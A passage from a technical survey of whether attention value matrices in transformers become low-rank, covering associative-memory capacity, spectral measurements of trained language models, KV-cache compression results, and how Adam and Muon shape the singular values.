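If the input vectors are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying W by e₃ gives exactly u₃. If the same is true of the answer vectors, W has N equal singular values.

*Birth of a Transformer* proves that when gradient descent trains a single matrix to predict one token from another, with the token vectors fixed, the matrix becomes a multiple of its starting value plus a weighted sum of outer products, one for each pair of input and output tokens. In the paper's simplified transformer, however, the copying head's value matrix was frozen at random values, and the output projection stored the associations between tokens. This evidence therefore concerns the product W_O W_V, not W_V alone.

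Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that storing N associations takes a rank far below N when the token vectors are random. Up to logarithmic factors, a d × d matrix can store about d² associations, and a matrix of rank m can store about md. The required rank therefore grows like N/d. This rank is enough because the output only has to have a larger dot product with the right answer's vector than with any other, and doesn't have to equal that vector.

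Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, find the exact limit for a full matrix, which is

d² ≈ 2N ln N

They also give a rough argument for it. With N associations stored in d dimensions, the right answer scores about 1, while each wrong answer gets a random score with standard deviation √N/d. The largest of N such scores is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero, and the memory fails when that score reaches 1. For d = 768, the limit is about 29,000 associations, 37 times the number of dimensions.

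We can extend this estimate to matrices of lower rank. Nichani and colleagues build a rank-m memory by multiplying the plain sum by a random projection onto m dimensions. This adds noise, and by the same reasoning most associations survive if m is at least about

2(1 + N/d) ln N

The table applies this estimate to d = 768.

| Associations | Rank of the plain sum | Rank that suffices for most of them |
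|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 768 | 32 |
| 3,000 | 768 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 768 | 260 |

By this estimate, a head of GPT-2's size, with a head dimension of 64, could store about 2,400 associations. A rank-one memory would be useless for this task because it could return only two answers, one for positive multiples of its single direction and one for negative multiples.

The gap between the last two columns is a problem for the view that a matrix has only as many strong directions as its task needs. Nichani and colleagues point out that one step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces the plain sum. For 1,000 associations, that gives a matrix of rank 768 when a rank of about 32 would be enough. The low-rank version appears when the architecture forces W to be a product of two narrow matrices. In an attention head, these are W_O and W_V, so a head that stores many associations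 should reach the full rank that its head dimension allows.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) also analyse this narrow case in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. They calculate the capacity of two-layer linear networks, which have the same form as W_O W_V, and predict the spectrum of the learned weights. Comparing such a prediction with the spectrum of a trained head would be a more precise test than comparing ranks.

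### Facts in a transformer

In a full transformer, the task alone doesn't determine which matrix stores the facts. Nichani and colleagues use prompts that contain a subject (such as a country) and a relation (such as "capital") among irrelevant tokens. They construct two one-layer transformers that always answer correctly.

The first stores all the facts in its attention heads. W_O W_V maps each subject to the sum of the answers connected with it, and each relation to the sum of its possible answers. For France and "capital", the subject's sum includes Paris and the French president, and the relation's sum includes Paris and every other capital. Only Paris appears in both sums, so it gets the highest score. Each head can handle roughly as many subjects and relations as its head dimension, so its value-output product uses all the rank available.

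The second construction stores the facts in the feedforward block. The heads only have to copy the subject and the relation, and together their value-output products form the identity matrix. The rank is high again, this time because the feedforward block needs the whole vectors.

Nichani and colleagues confirmed in experiments with trained models that attention and feedforward parameters can substitute for each other, as long as the attention layer is large enough. They did not report the rank of the trained value matrices, but their result makes the task-based view harder to test, because the number of directions a head needs depends on what the rest of the network does.

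The data can also determine the order in which directions appear. Nichani and colleagues analyse a simplified version of the model without the softmax, trained by gradient flow from small weights. If there are many more subjects than relations, each relation appears in far more examples than each subject, and the model learns the relations first. For a time, it outputs a random capital when asked for the capital of France. In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the loss levelled off at ln 8, the loss from guessing among those eight answers. If only the relation entries of W_O W_V have grown by then, as in the theorem, the matrix has at most four strong directions, and the model needs more to tell the subjects apart.

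### Low-rank inputs in time-series models

The data can also limit the rank through the inputs. Suppose all the token vectors lie in a k-dimensional subspace, and P is the projection onto it. Then W_V P x = W_V x for every token x, so W_V P, which has rank at most k, gives the same outputs as W_V on these tokens.

Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformers for Time Series*, extend this argument to inputs that are only approximately low-rank. They prove that if the singular values of the matrix of token vectors are small after the first k, query, key and value matrices of rank k can reproduce the layer's output with a small error. They also construct high-rank inputs for which any low-rank replacement of certain value matrices causes a substantial error.

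Chronos, a large forecasting model, has the same architecture as T5, a language model. Each Chronos token represents one number from a time series, and similar numbers have similar vectors, so the vectors lie close to a space of few dimensions. T5's token vectors spread over many more dimensions. The numerical rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above a set fraction of the largest. As the models get wider, the numerical rank of the query matrices stays low in Chronos but grows almost in proportion to the width in T5.

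Compression experiments that include the value matrices give similar results. When Yu and colleagues cut the attention matrices to 24% of their original size by dropping small singular values, Chronos's errors rose by between 0.5% and 5.3%, depending on the measure and the test data, while T5's log-perplexity rose by 65%. The two models have the same architecture, so the data are the most likely reason for the difference. Yu and colleagues also trained Chronos models with low-rank attention matrices from the start, and report 65% less inference time and 81% less memory with no loss of accuracy.

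Low-rank weights are sufficient for low-rank inputs, but training doesn't have to produce them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and recorded the query matrices of a small Chronos model during training to see how low rank arises. The weights started very small, and the matrices became low-rank as the leading singular values outgrew the rest. They argue that this would be less likely with large initial weights, since nothing would remove the unused directions. In their explanation, the data determine which directions grow, and the small initial weights let those directions dominate.

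By the same reasoning, deeper layers should have higher rank. Yu and colleagues prove that an attention layer with a skip connection can raise the small singular values of its input, so later layers may receive vectors that spread over more dimensions. The query matrices of Chronos had higher numerical rank in deeper layers.

### Tests with a known rank

Suppose a task requires exactly k directions. If the task sets the rank, a value matrix that starts small should gain k strong directions and no more. The value-softmax mechanism would let one direction outgrow the others, which would bring the stable rank below k. Weight decay would remove the weakest directions first. Under the small-weights explanation, the rank would be below k early in training and rise later, so only the rank at the end of training could distinguish this explanation from the task-based one.

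Yu and colleagues came closest to running this test. They trained Chronos models of width 512 with fixed token vectors whose rank k they set to values from 1 to 32. Each number x became

T₁(x/15) u₁ + … + T_k(x/15) u_k

where the u's are perpendicular unit vectors and the T's are Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of polynomials of increasing degree. With k = 1, every token lies on a single line. The average numerical rank of the query matrices rose with k.

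This is good evidence that the data influence the rank, but it leaves the main question open for value matrices. The published curves are for W_Q, not W_V, and they average over layers, including later ones whose inputs can have rank higher than k. Part of the effect is guaranteed in the first layer, because Agarwal and colleagues' gradient formula limits the change in W_V to the span of the token vectors. The rank of that change can't exceed k, but it could still be lower.

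A regression task with several labels would be a cleaner test. If each input x came with k independent labels and the model had to predict all of them for x_q, the value-output product would need to copy exactly k coordinates. Researchers could vary k without changing the inputs, measure the singular values of W_O W_V throughout training, and repeat the runs with different initial weights and amounts of weight decay. If the product's rank fell below k without weight decay, the task could not be the whole explanation.

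## The view that value matrices in large trained models are far from rank one

Many large language models have public weights, so anyone can compute the singular values of their value matrices. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, the published figures make it unlikely that value-output products are nearly rank one, and results for larger models are similar. But some of the measurements are weak evidence because they are not very sensitive to a dominant direction.

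### Counting singular values

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a 12-layer model the size of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on 100 million words. They tracked the query, key, value and output matrices of each layer, with all 12 heads stacked into one 768 × 768 matrix. They defined a matrix's "effective rank" as the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. For all four types of matrix, the effective rank fell from about 590 at the start to between 550 and 575 after 30,000 steps. If every head had a rank-one W_V, the effective rank of the stacked value matrix could not exceed 12.

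This result is weak evidence for two reasons. First, the learning rate was set to rise over the first 32,000 steps, but training ended after 30,800, so the rate never reached its peak. Based on the published settings, an estimated three quarters of the random initial weights remained after weight decay. Second, the count can be high even when one direction dominates. If one direction held 96.5% of the squared size and the other 767 shared the rest equally, the count would still be about 550, although the stable rank would be 1.04.

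Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, measured the rank of the value vectors V = W_V X instead of the weights. They ran GPT-2, Llama and Gemma models on stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia text and Python code, using texts with as many tokens as the value vectors have dimensions. The ranks were very high in the middle layers. The exceptions came from GPT-2 on code, where many tokens repeat.

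The tolerance is lenient, since a singular value counts toward the rank if it is more than 0.001 times the largest one. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and sixty-three of 0.0011 would have full rank by this measure and a stable rank of 1.0001. The measure was used to check a full-rank condition in a proof about attention sinks, and it is suited to that, but it doesn't show whether one direction dominates. In *SETOL* (2025), a theory of neural network spectra, well-trained rectangular layers should have full rank and no "rank collapse", but this only requires every singular value to be above zero, so one direction could still dominate.

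### How much the largest directions hold

The share of a matrix's squared size that lies in its largest directions is more informative. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) report this share for the value matrices of ten models in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*. They compare each matrix with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a large matrix of pure noise. They count singular values above the range expected from noise as outliers and interpret them as learned structure.

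The paper's method estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value, and this estimate is too low even for a matrix of pure noise. Many singular values of a random matrix would therefore count as outliers. The table compares the paper's averages per layer with the approximate figures that the same rule would give for a random matrix of the same shape. The figures for the random matrix come from standard formulas, not from the paper.

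| Model | Singular values of W_V | Outliers | Outliers if random | Share of squared size in outliers | Share if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,392 | 1,290 | 79.0% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1,024 | 219 | 140 | 43.1% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 212 | 140 | 43.6% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 512 | 73 | 46 | 25.7% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 256 | 27 | 26 | 18.2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 128 | 13 | 12 | 15.6% | 15% |

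By this test, the value matrices of the two smallest Qwen models are almost indistinguishable from noise. Those of the larger models show more structure but are still far from rank one. All the models in the table except LLaMA-2-7B use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one value matrix. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, has eight value matrices per layer. If each had rank one, eight singular values would account for all of the squared size of the layer's W_V, but the largest 219 account for only 43%.

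On average, with larger matrices counting for more, the top direction of a single value matrix holds no more than the share in the table. That corresponds to a stable rank of at least 2.3 for LLaMA-3-8B and 6.4 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The true values are probably much higher, because the bound treats all the outliers as top directions of individual matrices. For LLaMA-2-7B, the bound is only 1.3, so these figures alone don't rule out a dominant direction.

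Dewage and colleagues conclude that grouped-query attention sharply reduces the structure in W_V, since LLaMA-3-8B has only about a sixth as many outliers as LLaMA-2-7B. Most of that drop occurs because the matrix has only a quarter as many singular values. But W_V does look more random than the same model's key matrix, which has the same shape but 341 outliers. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares query and output matrices in three language models and finds that the output matrices stay closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law. The value side of attention therefore seems to have flatter spectra.

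### What happens when small singular values go

Removing small singular values from W_V can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, which suggests that a flat, random-looking spectrum doesn't mean training left most of the matrix unchanged. In LLaMA-3-8B, Dewage and colleagues set 7,013 of W_V's singular values to zero, about a fifth of the total, choosing them at random from those below the threshold. Accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, which is no better than guessing. Removing 47,676 below-threshold values from the output matrices lowered accuracy by only 5.4 points.

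Accuracy fell by 17 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, but only 3 points on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The result comes from one random selection in one model, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that one direction of each value matrix accounts for nearly all of its effect.

Engineers also have reason to study this question, because a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it generates text. If W_K or W_V had low rank, the model could store fewer numbers per token, and a head with a rank-one W_V would need only one number per token for its values.

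Most studies that treat the key and value matrices separately find that the value matrices tolerate less compression. *STAR-KV* (Bhatnagar, Moradifirouzabadi et al., 2026) divided each singular value by the largest one in its matrix and found that in LLaMA-2-7B the spectrum of W_V is typically flatter than that of W_K. Reducing both matrices to the same rank r therefore typically leaves a larger relative error, σᵣ₊₁/σ₁, in W_V. *ARA* (2025), which uses a training procedure to choose the rank of each matrix, heavily compressed the query and key matrices of the same model but left many value matrices uncompressed. *DynaCalKV* (2026) reports substantially higher Fisher information for the value projection than for the key projection, which means that the loss is more sensitive to changes in the value projection.

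*GA-SVD* (2026) used a search procedure that gave the key and value matrices of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B much smaller ranks than the feedforward matrices, which seems to count against this view. But in Mistral-7B, grouped-query attention limits the key and value matrices to a rank of 1,024, well below the limit for the feedforward matrices, so part of the difference comes from their shape. The result also doesn't show that values are more compressible than keys, because it compares both with the feedforward matrices.

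Value matrices are still somewhat compressible. Bhatnagar and colleagues cut the combined storage for keys and values by up to 75% with little loss of accuracy, using a short training run to choose the ranks. In a model with 128 numbers per head, a 75% cut leaves 32 on average. When they used the same rank everywhere without the training run, accuracy fell by 26%.

Compression results are indirect evidence about the spectrum, because they also depend on the inputs. Yu and colleagues showed for time-series models that a low-rank W_V can be enough for a layer just because its tokens occupy few dimensions. But this makes the poor compressibility of values more informative, because a W_V dominated by one direction should be easy to compress whatever the inputs.

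### A test that applies the head twice

The strongest evidence on the value-output product comes from a study with a different aim. In *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, Feng and Li (2026) examined what happens when a head's map T = W_O W_V is applied to its own output. For some heads, T² is close to a multiple of T, so the second application mostly just rescales the output. They score each head by the squared cosine between T² and T, treating each matrix as one long vector. The score is 1 if T² is an exact multiple of T.

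This matters here because every rank-one matrix with a nonzero trace scores exactly 1. If T = σ u vᵀ, then

T² = σ² (v·u) u vᵀ = trace(T) T

Many matrices of higher rank also score 1, including the identity. The share of heads that could be rank one should therefore be no larger than the share that score high. This follows from Feng and Li's numbers, though they don't draw the conclusion themselves.

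They scored all 15,936 heads of six models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters. The share with a score of at least 0.9 ranged from 3.98% in Qwen2.5-72B to 8.00% in OLMo-2-13B. The highest score in any model was 0.989, so no head was exactly rank one with a nonzero trace. This agrees with their check of nine models, in which all 14,608 W_O and W_V factors had full rank.

The ceiling of 4–8% applies only to heads extremely close to rank one. If u and v are perpendicular, the trace is zero and T² vanishes. If they are almost perpendicular, T² is small and the minor directions of T can dominate it, which lowers the score. In a model of width 4,096, two random directions have a dot product of only about 1/64, so u and v will normally be almost perpendicular unless training aligns them. By a rough calculation for random directions, a head with a stable rank of 1.01 would score at least 0.9 about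 two thirds of the time, but a head with a stable rank of 1.1 almost never would.

A second experiment by Feng and Li allows a stricter test. They scrambled each of the 7,304 heads in nine models with up to 7 billion parameters eight times. Scrambling kept the singular values of T and the spaces it reads from and writes to, but changed how the directions in one space were paired with those in the other. A rank-one matrix stays rank one when scrambled, so its score should usually stay high.

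The median score instead fell from 0.336 to about 0.0001. None of the 58,432 scrambled matrices reached 0.85, although 510 of the original heads had scored 0.9 or more, so low rank can't be why those heads scored so highly. By the same rough calculation as before, a head with a stable rank of 1.01 should reach 0.85 in about 70% of its scrambles, and one with a stable rank of 1.05 in about a third. So hardly any of the 7,304 heads can be that close to rank one. Feng and Li note that the highest scrambled score came from a head that was nearly rank one, so such heads may exist as rare exceptions.

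The scrambled scores also give an idea of the typical rank. A randomly oriented matrix with n equal singular values scores about 1/n² on average. Feng and Li repeated the test with fully random rotations and found a median of 0.00017, roughly what 50 to 70 equal singular values would give. This implies that in a typical head the top direction accounts for at most about 7% of the squared size of W_O W_V, a stable rank of 14 or more. The estimate is only approximate because it pools models with different head dimensions. But unlike the number of singular values needed to reach 99%, the estimate would fall sharply if one direction dominated.

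### Changes during training and across layers

These measurements describe finished models, whereas *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the stable rank of every weight matrix during training. The study compared ordinary transformers with versions without feedforward blocks. The models had 6 to 87 million parameters and were trained on up to 105 billion tokens.

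In all the models studied, the spectra of the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. But the stable rank of the matrices that write to the token vectors kept rising while the learning rate was constant, and fell only when the learning rate was lowered at the end. In ordinary transformers, this happened in the feedforward down projection, the matrix that writes the feedforward block's output. In the attention-only models, it happened in W_O, the only matrix in those models that writes to the token vectors.

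Ndubuaku and colleagues give less detail about W_V. They state that its spectrum is nearly the same under AdamW and Muon, while Muon kept the query and key spectra two to three times flatter than AdamW did. They published curves only for the query matrices and the matrices that write content, so readers can't tell how flat W_V is or whether its stable rank rises.

The rise in the stable rank of W_O fits training that adds directions one after another better than it fits a slow drift toward rank one. This evidence is indirect, because the stable rank of W_O doesn't determine that of W_O W_V. The rest of the network also affects how much the attention layers have to learn, since rank grew in the feedforward blocks instead when they were available.

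In *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, Garbers and Oh (2026) found that entropy-based effective rank dropped in the last few layers of eleven GPT-2-style models trained on different languages and texts. The drop was largest in W_O and the feedforward down projection, whose overall magnitude grew with depth. The last layers therefore write to the residual stream more strongly, but along fewer directions.

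Garbers and Oh measured W_V only as part of a single matrix that also contains the queries and keys, and they list this grouping as a limitation. If the rank of W_V had collapsed in the last layers, the queries and keys, which make up the other two thirds of the matrix, could have hidden much of the drop. The smaller drop they found in the combined matrix is therefore weak evidence either way. It would be useful to measure the three separately in the last layers, since those layers look like the best place to find low-rank value matrices.

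### Flat weights and concentrated activations

Most studies that report low rank in attention measure what the weights produce on real text rather than the weights themselves. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, measured both for queries and keys in five models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The key-query product W_Qᵀ W_K needed 38 to 75 of its 64 or 128 possible directions to reach 90% of its squared Frobenius norm, and the top direction held 4–6%.

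Lee then computed the attention scores for 256-token passages from five books and subtracted each token's average score, which softmax ignores. The resulting matrices needed only 2 to 11 directions to reach 90%, and the top direction alone held 41–72%. The weights spread their strength over many directions, but any one passage uses few of them. Lee argues that this lets the same head handle many kinds of text.

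Values seem to behave similarly. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports low stable ranks for the query, key and value vectors in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with slightly higher ranks for the value vectors. *Swift-SVD* (2026) shows singular values of up to 100,000 for the key and value modules of Llama-7B, far above the median. These figures presumably include the size of the inputs, since weights alone could hardly produce numbers that large. Attention outputs also have a faster-decaying spectrum than other activations, according to *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025).

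A full-rank W_V can easily produce value vectors with a low stable rank. Súkeník and colleagues found that the token vectors in a text point in similar directions on average, in every layer they examined. If n token vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of 0.5, about half of their total squared length lies along one shared direction, so the stable rank of the token matrix X is at most about 2. Multiplying X by W_V will often preserve much of that concentration.

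The shared part says nothing about which tokens a head reads. Suppose every token vector is a common vector m plus an individual part eⱼ. The attention weights sum to one, so

W_V X a = W_V m + W_V (a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ)

The first term, the average value vector, is the same for every attention pattern. It can dominate the stable rank of V even when the tokens' individual differences from that average span many dimensions. Measuring how much information a head can select from particular tokens would require subtracting the average before computing the rank.

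### How the low-rank side can respond

Researchers who expect low rank can reply that a value matrix can have both a dominant direction and a long tail of smaller singular values. This is a good answer to the counts by Manna and colleagues and by Súkeník and colleagues, which would be high even if one direction dominated. But it doesn't explain the shares in the grouped-query models or the scrambling test, which are sensitive to the largest singular values and show that they don't dominate.

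They can also point out that their theorems either describe normalised limits, which training may approach very slowly, or assume very small initial weights. A high stable rank at the end of a normal training run therefore doesn't contradict the theorems. An experiment by Garbers and Oh supports the idea that initial weights have a lasting effect. They trained GPT-2-style models from initial weights with artificial spectra, and 90,000 training steps only partly overwrote those spectra.

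This defence upholds the theorems but makes them less relevant to large models. If the low-rank part would take far longer than any real training run to dominate, the limit doesn't describe the matrices that people use. Longer training might not bring those matrices close to rank one either, since the strongest proofs assume a single error direction.

The remaining possibility is that training adds a low-rank change, which the random starting weights hide. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found changes of low stable rank in small models, but a large model's final weights aren't enough to tell whether the same happens there. This could be tested on OLMo-1B and Pythia-2.8B, since Feng and Li worked with saved versions of both that go back to initialization. Subtracting each head's initial W_O W_V from later versions would show whether one direction dominates the change. If the singular values of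 the change are as evenly spread as those of the final matrix, the random starting weights can't explain the final matrix's high rank.

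## Whether the choice of optimiser changes the result

Most of the proofs so far assume gradient flow, but the usual optimiser for language models is AdamW. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser. Both AdamW and Muon rescale the gradient before applying it, which can change the gradient's rank.

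In the simplest models, the gradient always points in one direction, and the value matrix approaches rank one under both Muon and Adam. When the gradient has several directions, Muon strengthens the weak ones, while Adam's effect depends on the coordinates in which the weights are written.

### The update rules

Plain gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient from a weight matrix W. Adam keeps two running averages for each entry, m for the gradient and v for its square, and updates

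W ← W − η m / (√v + ε)

where the division is entry by entry and ε is a tiny constant. The size of an entry's step depends on how consistent its gradient has been, and hardly at all on how large it is. AdamW adds weight decay.

Muon keeps a running sum of gradients, the momentum matrix M. If M has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, Muon drops the singular values in S and updates

W ← W − η UVᵀ

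The nonzero singular values of Muon's update are all equal when it is computed exactly. In practice, Muon uses a fast approximation, which can leave very small singular values below the rest.

Suppose the first gradient has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and the second has rows (0, 0) and (0, −2). Both gradients have rank one. The table shows the updates, without η and the minus sign, when the running averages weight both steps equally.

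| Optimiser | First update (rows) | Its stable rank | Stable rank of second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | (4, 2), (2, 1) | 1 | 1.13 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 1 | 1.40 |
| Muon | (0.8, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 2 |

On the first step, Adam keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. The signs of a rank-one matrix also form a rank-one matrix, since the sign of a product is the product of the signs. However, the direction changes from (2, 1) to (1, 1). On the second step, Adam rescales the bottom-right entry differently from the others, which strengthens the weaker direction. Muon gives both directions equal weight, and exact Muon would do so even if the second gradient were a thousand times smaller.

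### When the gradient keeps one direction

Adam can also preserve rank one over many steps. Suppose every gradient is a fixed column vector b times a row vector that changes over time. In row k of the matrix, m is then proportional to bₖ and √v is proportional to |bₖ|. Each entry of m/√v is the sign of bₖ times a number that depends only on the entry's column, so the update has rank one, apart from the effect of ε. The same holds if the row vector is fixed and the column vector changes.

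This applies to the simplest models in Varre and colleagues and in Chen and Luo, although neither paper derives it. In the value-softmax model with logistic loss, Adam would change V along the signs of β*, while Muon would change it along β* itself. In the first stage of Chen and Luo's model, Adam would align W_V with the signs of the condensation direction.

The rank-one part would also grow much faster than under gradient flow, because Muon's steps don't shrink with the gradient. Gradient flow takes about a million times as long to grow it from size 14 to size 28 as to reach 14, while Muon with a constant step size takes the same number of steps for both.

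Adam may weaken the link between low rank and polarisation. Theorists often replace Adam with sign descent, which moves every entry by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. In the value-softmax model, sign descent moves all the value vectors at the same speed, no matter how little attention their tokens receive, so the gaps in usefulness between tokens stop widening. Attention still settles on the most useful token, because its score always rises while the other tokens' scores eventually fall. But the learned part of V is spread evenly over all the tokens instead of lining up with the most useful one.

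In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) study a linear map W that must send one input x to one output y. They prove that sign descent and Muon, both starting from zero, converge to different rank-one matrices. For x = (2, 1), sign descent reaches y times the row (1/3, 1/3), and Muon reaches y times the row (2/5, 1/5).

### Adam's result depends on the basis

With more varied data, the choice of coordinates can affect what a model learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studies models that depend on two factors only through their product, as an attention head depends on W_O and W_V. Rotating both factors in matching ways leaves the product unchanged. Singh proves that gradient descent and Muon learn the same product whether they start from the original factors or the rotated ones, but that Adam generally does not, because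 it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring before rotating gives a different result from squaring after. The same is true of any optimiser that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry.

This doesn't prove that Adam finds solutions of higher rank. Singh's evidence for that comes from experiments, mainly on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from a limited number of measurements. The 462 measurements were twice the number of degrees of freedom in a rank-3 matrix but fewer than the matrix's 1,600 entries, so many matrices of higher rank also fit the data. The factors started near zero, and there was no weight decay.

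| Version of Adam | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Adam | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| One scale for each row of a factor | 0.461 | 9.0 |
| One scale for all entries | 0.201 | 5.4 |

The middle version restores the rotation symmetry but still gives different rows different step sizes. It closes about 60% of the gap in effective rank, so Adam's dependence on coordinates accounts for much of its higher rank here, and the unequal step sizes account for the rest. This is good causal evidence about a small matrix problem, because Singh changed only how Adam scales its steps.

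Of nine optimisers, the four that respect the symmetry recovered the matrix better than the five that don't. But in further tests, Shampoo, which respects the symmetry, did worse than Adam at four of five matrix sizes when one of its settings stayed fixed. A version of sign descent with momentum, which breaks the symmetry, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough. Respecting the symmetry is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a low-rank solution.

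Singh also trained small transformers on modular addition and measured the effective rank of the change in the key-query product from its initial value. It was 12.3 under stochastic gradient descent, 14.2 under Adam with a single scale and 17.1 under ordinary Adam. The value-output product has the same symmetry, but Singh did not measure its rank.

### Muon and the weaker directions

Under gradient descent from small weights, strong directions grow first, so the rank can pass close to one before it rises. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, show that Muon removes this delay in matrix factorisation. They assume that the factors are balanced and already line up with the target's singular directions. For a product of two factors, a singular value σ with target μ then obeys

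gradient descent: dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ)

Muon: dσ/dt = 2√σ while σ is below μ

Under Muon, √σ grows at a constant speed that doesn't depend on the target. In the earlier example with targets 4, 2 and 1, all three singular values grow together until time 1, when the smallest reaches its target. The other two reach theirs at times 1.4 and 2. The effective rank falls only from 3.0 to 2.6, whereas under gradient descent it dropped to about 1.07 before rising again.

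Muon also removes unneeded directions faster than gradient descent. If the target in some direction is zero, Muon removes a leftover singular value of 0.01 by time 0.1, while gradient descent removes only two thirds of it by time 100. Muon can therefore reach a low-rank solution sooner if the task is low-rank. In Singh's matrix experiments, Muon did better than gradient descent on exactly low-rank targets, but worse once more than about 4% of the target's squared size lay outside its three main directions.

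Language contains many rare facts, each of which may need its own direction. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a matrix that stores facts as a sum of rank-one terms. At the start of training, the strength of each term in the gradient is roughly proportional to how often the fact appears. If the most common 20% of facts make up 80% of the examples, gradient descent strengthens each common fact about 16 times as fast as each rare one. Muon strengthens them at almost the same rate. Adam can do either, depending on the coordinates in which the facts' vectors are written, the kind of dependence Singh describes.

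They then trained models with 160 million parameters to answer questions about fictional people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The table shows how often the first token of the answer was correct after 10,000 steps.

| Optimiser | 96 examples per person | 24 examples | 6 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 100% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Muon for value, output and feedforward matrices, Adam for queries and keys | 100% | 99.8% | 95.4% |
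| Muon for queries and keys, Adam for the rest | 100% | 94.0% | 28.6% |
| Adam | 100% | 89.0% | 26.4% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 42.2% | 29.4% | 12.6% |

Nearly all of Muon's advantage on the rarest people came from the value, output and feedforward matrices. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the value and output matrices from that of the feedforward block, which can also store facts.

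In a second experiment, on ordinary web text, Adam and Muon did give different results. Switching only the value and output matrices from Adam to Muon closed 45% of the gap in validation loss between the two optimisers, compared with 9% for the query and key matrices. Muon also spread the singular values of the value and output matrices more evenly throughout training, so the matrices had a higher effective rank and their ten largest singular values made up a smaller share of the sum of all their squared singular values. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model, with 700 million parameters. They trained the smaller model without weight decay, so weight decay can't explain the difference there.

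These experiments show that Muon flattens the spectra and improves recall of rare facts, but not that the first change causes the second. Muon could learn rare facts faster, with higher rank as a side effect. One test would be to train with Muon while capping the rank of W_O W_V at various levels, and see whether accuracy falls on rare facts before it falls on common ones.

Qu and colleagues also found that, in models with 561 million parameters, the average stable rank of the query, key and value matrices was higher under Muon than under Adam. Value matrices may not always follow that average, since W_V had nearly the same spectrum under Muon and AdamW in the study of attention-only transformers. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports that, under AdamW, output projections that started at zero gained rank slowly and were still gaining it when training ended. It also notes that AdamW "collapses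 rank and still performs well".

Adam gives higher rank than gradient descent in Singh's experiments but often lower rank than Muon in language models. These results are compatible because they compare Adam with different optimisers on different data.

### Falling stable rank and failed training runs

AdamW can bring attention weights close to rank one when training becomes unstable. In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the gradients suddenly exploded. In a model with 5 million parameters, the average stable rank of the early layers fell sharply around step 20,000, and training failed around step 30,000.

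They propose a feedback loop. If the token vectors and the errors passed back to an attention layer span at most r dimensions, the gradients of its query, key, value and output matrices all have rank at most r. Under further assumptions about how the inputs and errors line up with a matrix, such gradients strengthen its dominant direction. If the matrix keeps the same overall size, its largest singular value then grows:

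σ₁ = ‖W‖ / √(stable rank)

At a fixed Frobenius norm, a drop in stable rank from 16 to 1 makes the largest singular value, σ₁, four times as large. If neighbouring layers also amplify similar directions, the effect multiplies with depth. Ren and colleagues state that if each of L layers amplifies some direction by at least M, and the alignment between neighbouring layers is at least a, then the whole network amplifies some direction by at least (aM)ᴸ/a. With aM = 1.2 and 24 layers, this bound is at least 79.

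This bound does not hold in general. Its proof requires each layer to align with the main direction of the entire product below it, but the theorem assumes only that neighbouring layers align. For three layers with M = 2 and a = 0.71, the bound gives an amplification of at least 4. But if the outer two layers have rank one and the middle one has singular values 2 and 1.9, the middle layer's two directions can nearly cancel and leave an amplification of only 0.2. The bound does hold if every layer's map has rank one, so it may be roughly right after a severe collapse. For attention layers, the theory gives only an upper limit on amplification. Low stable rank raises that limit but doesn't guarantee that the layer reaches it.

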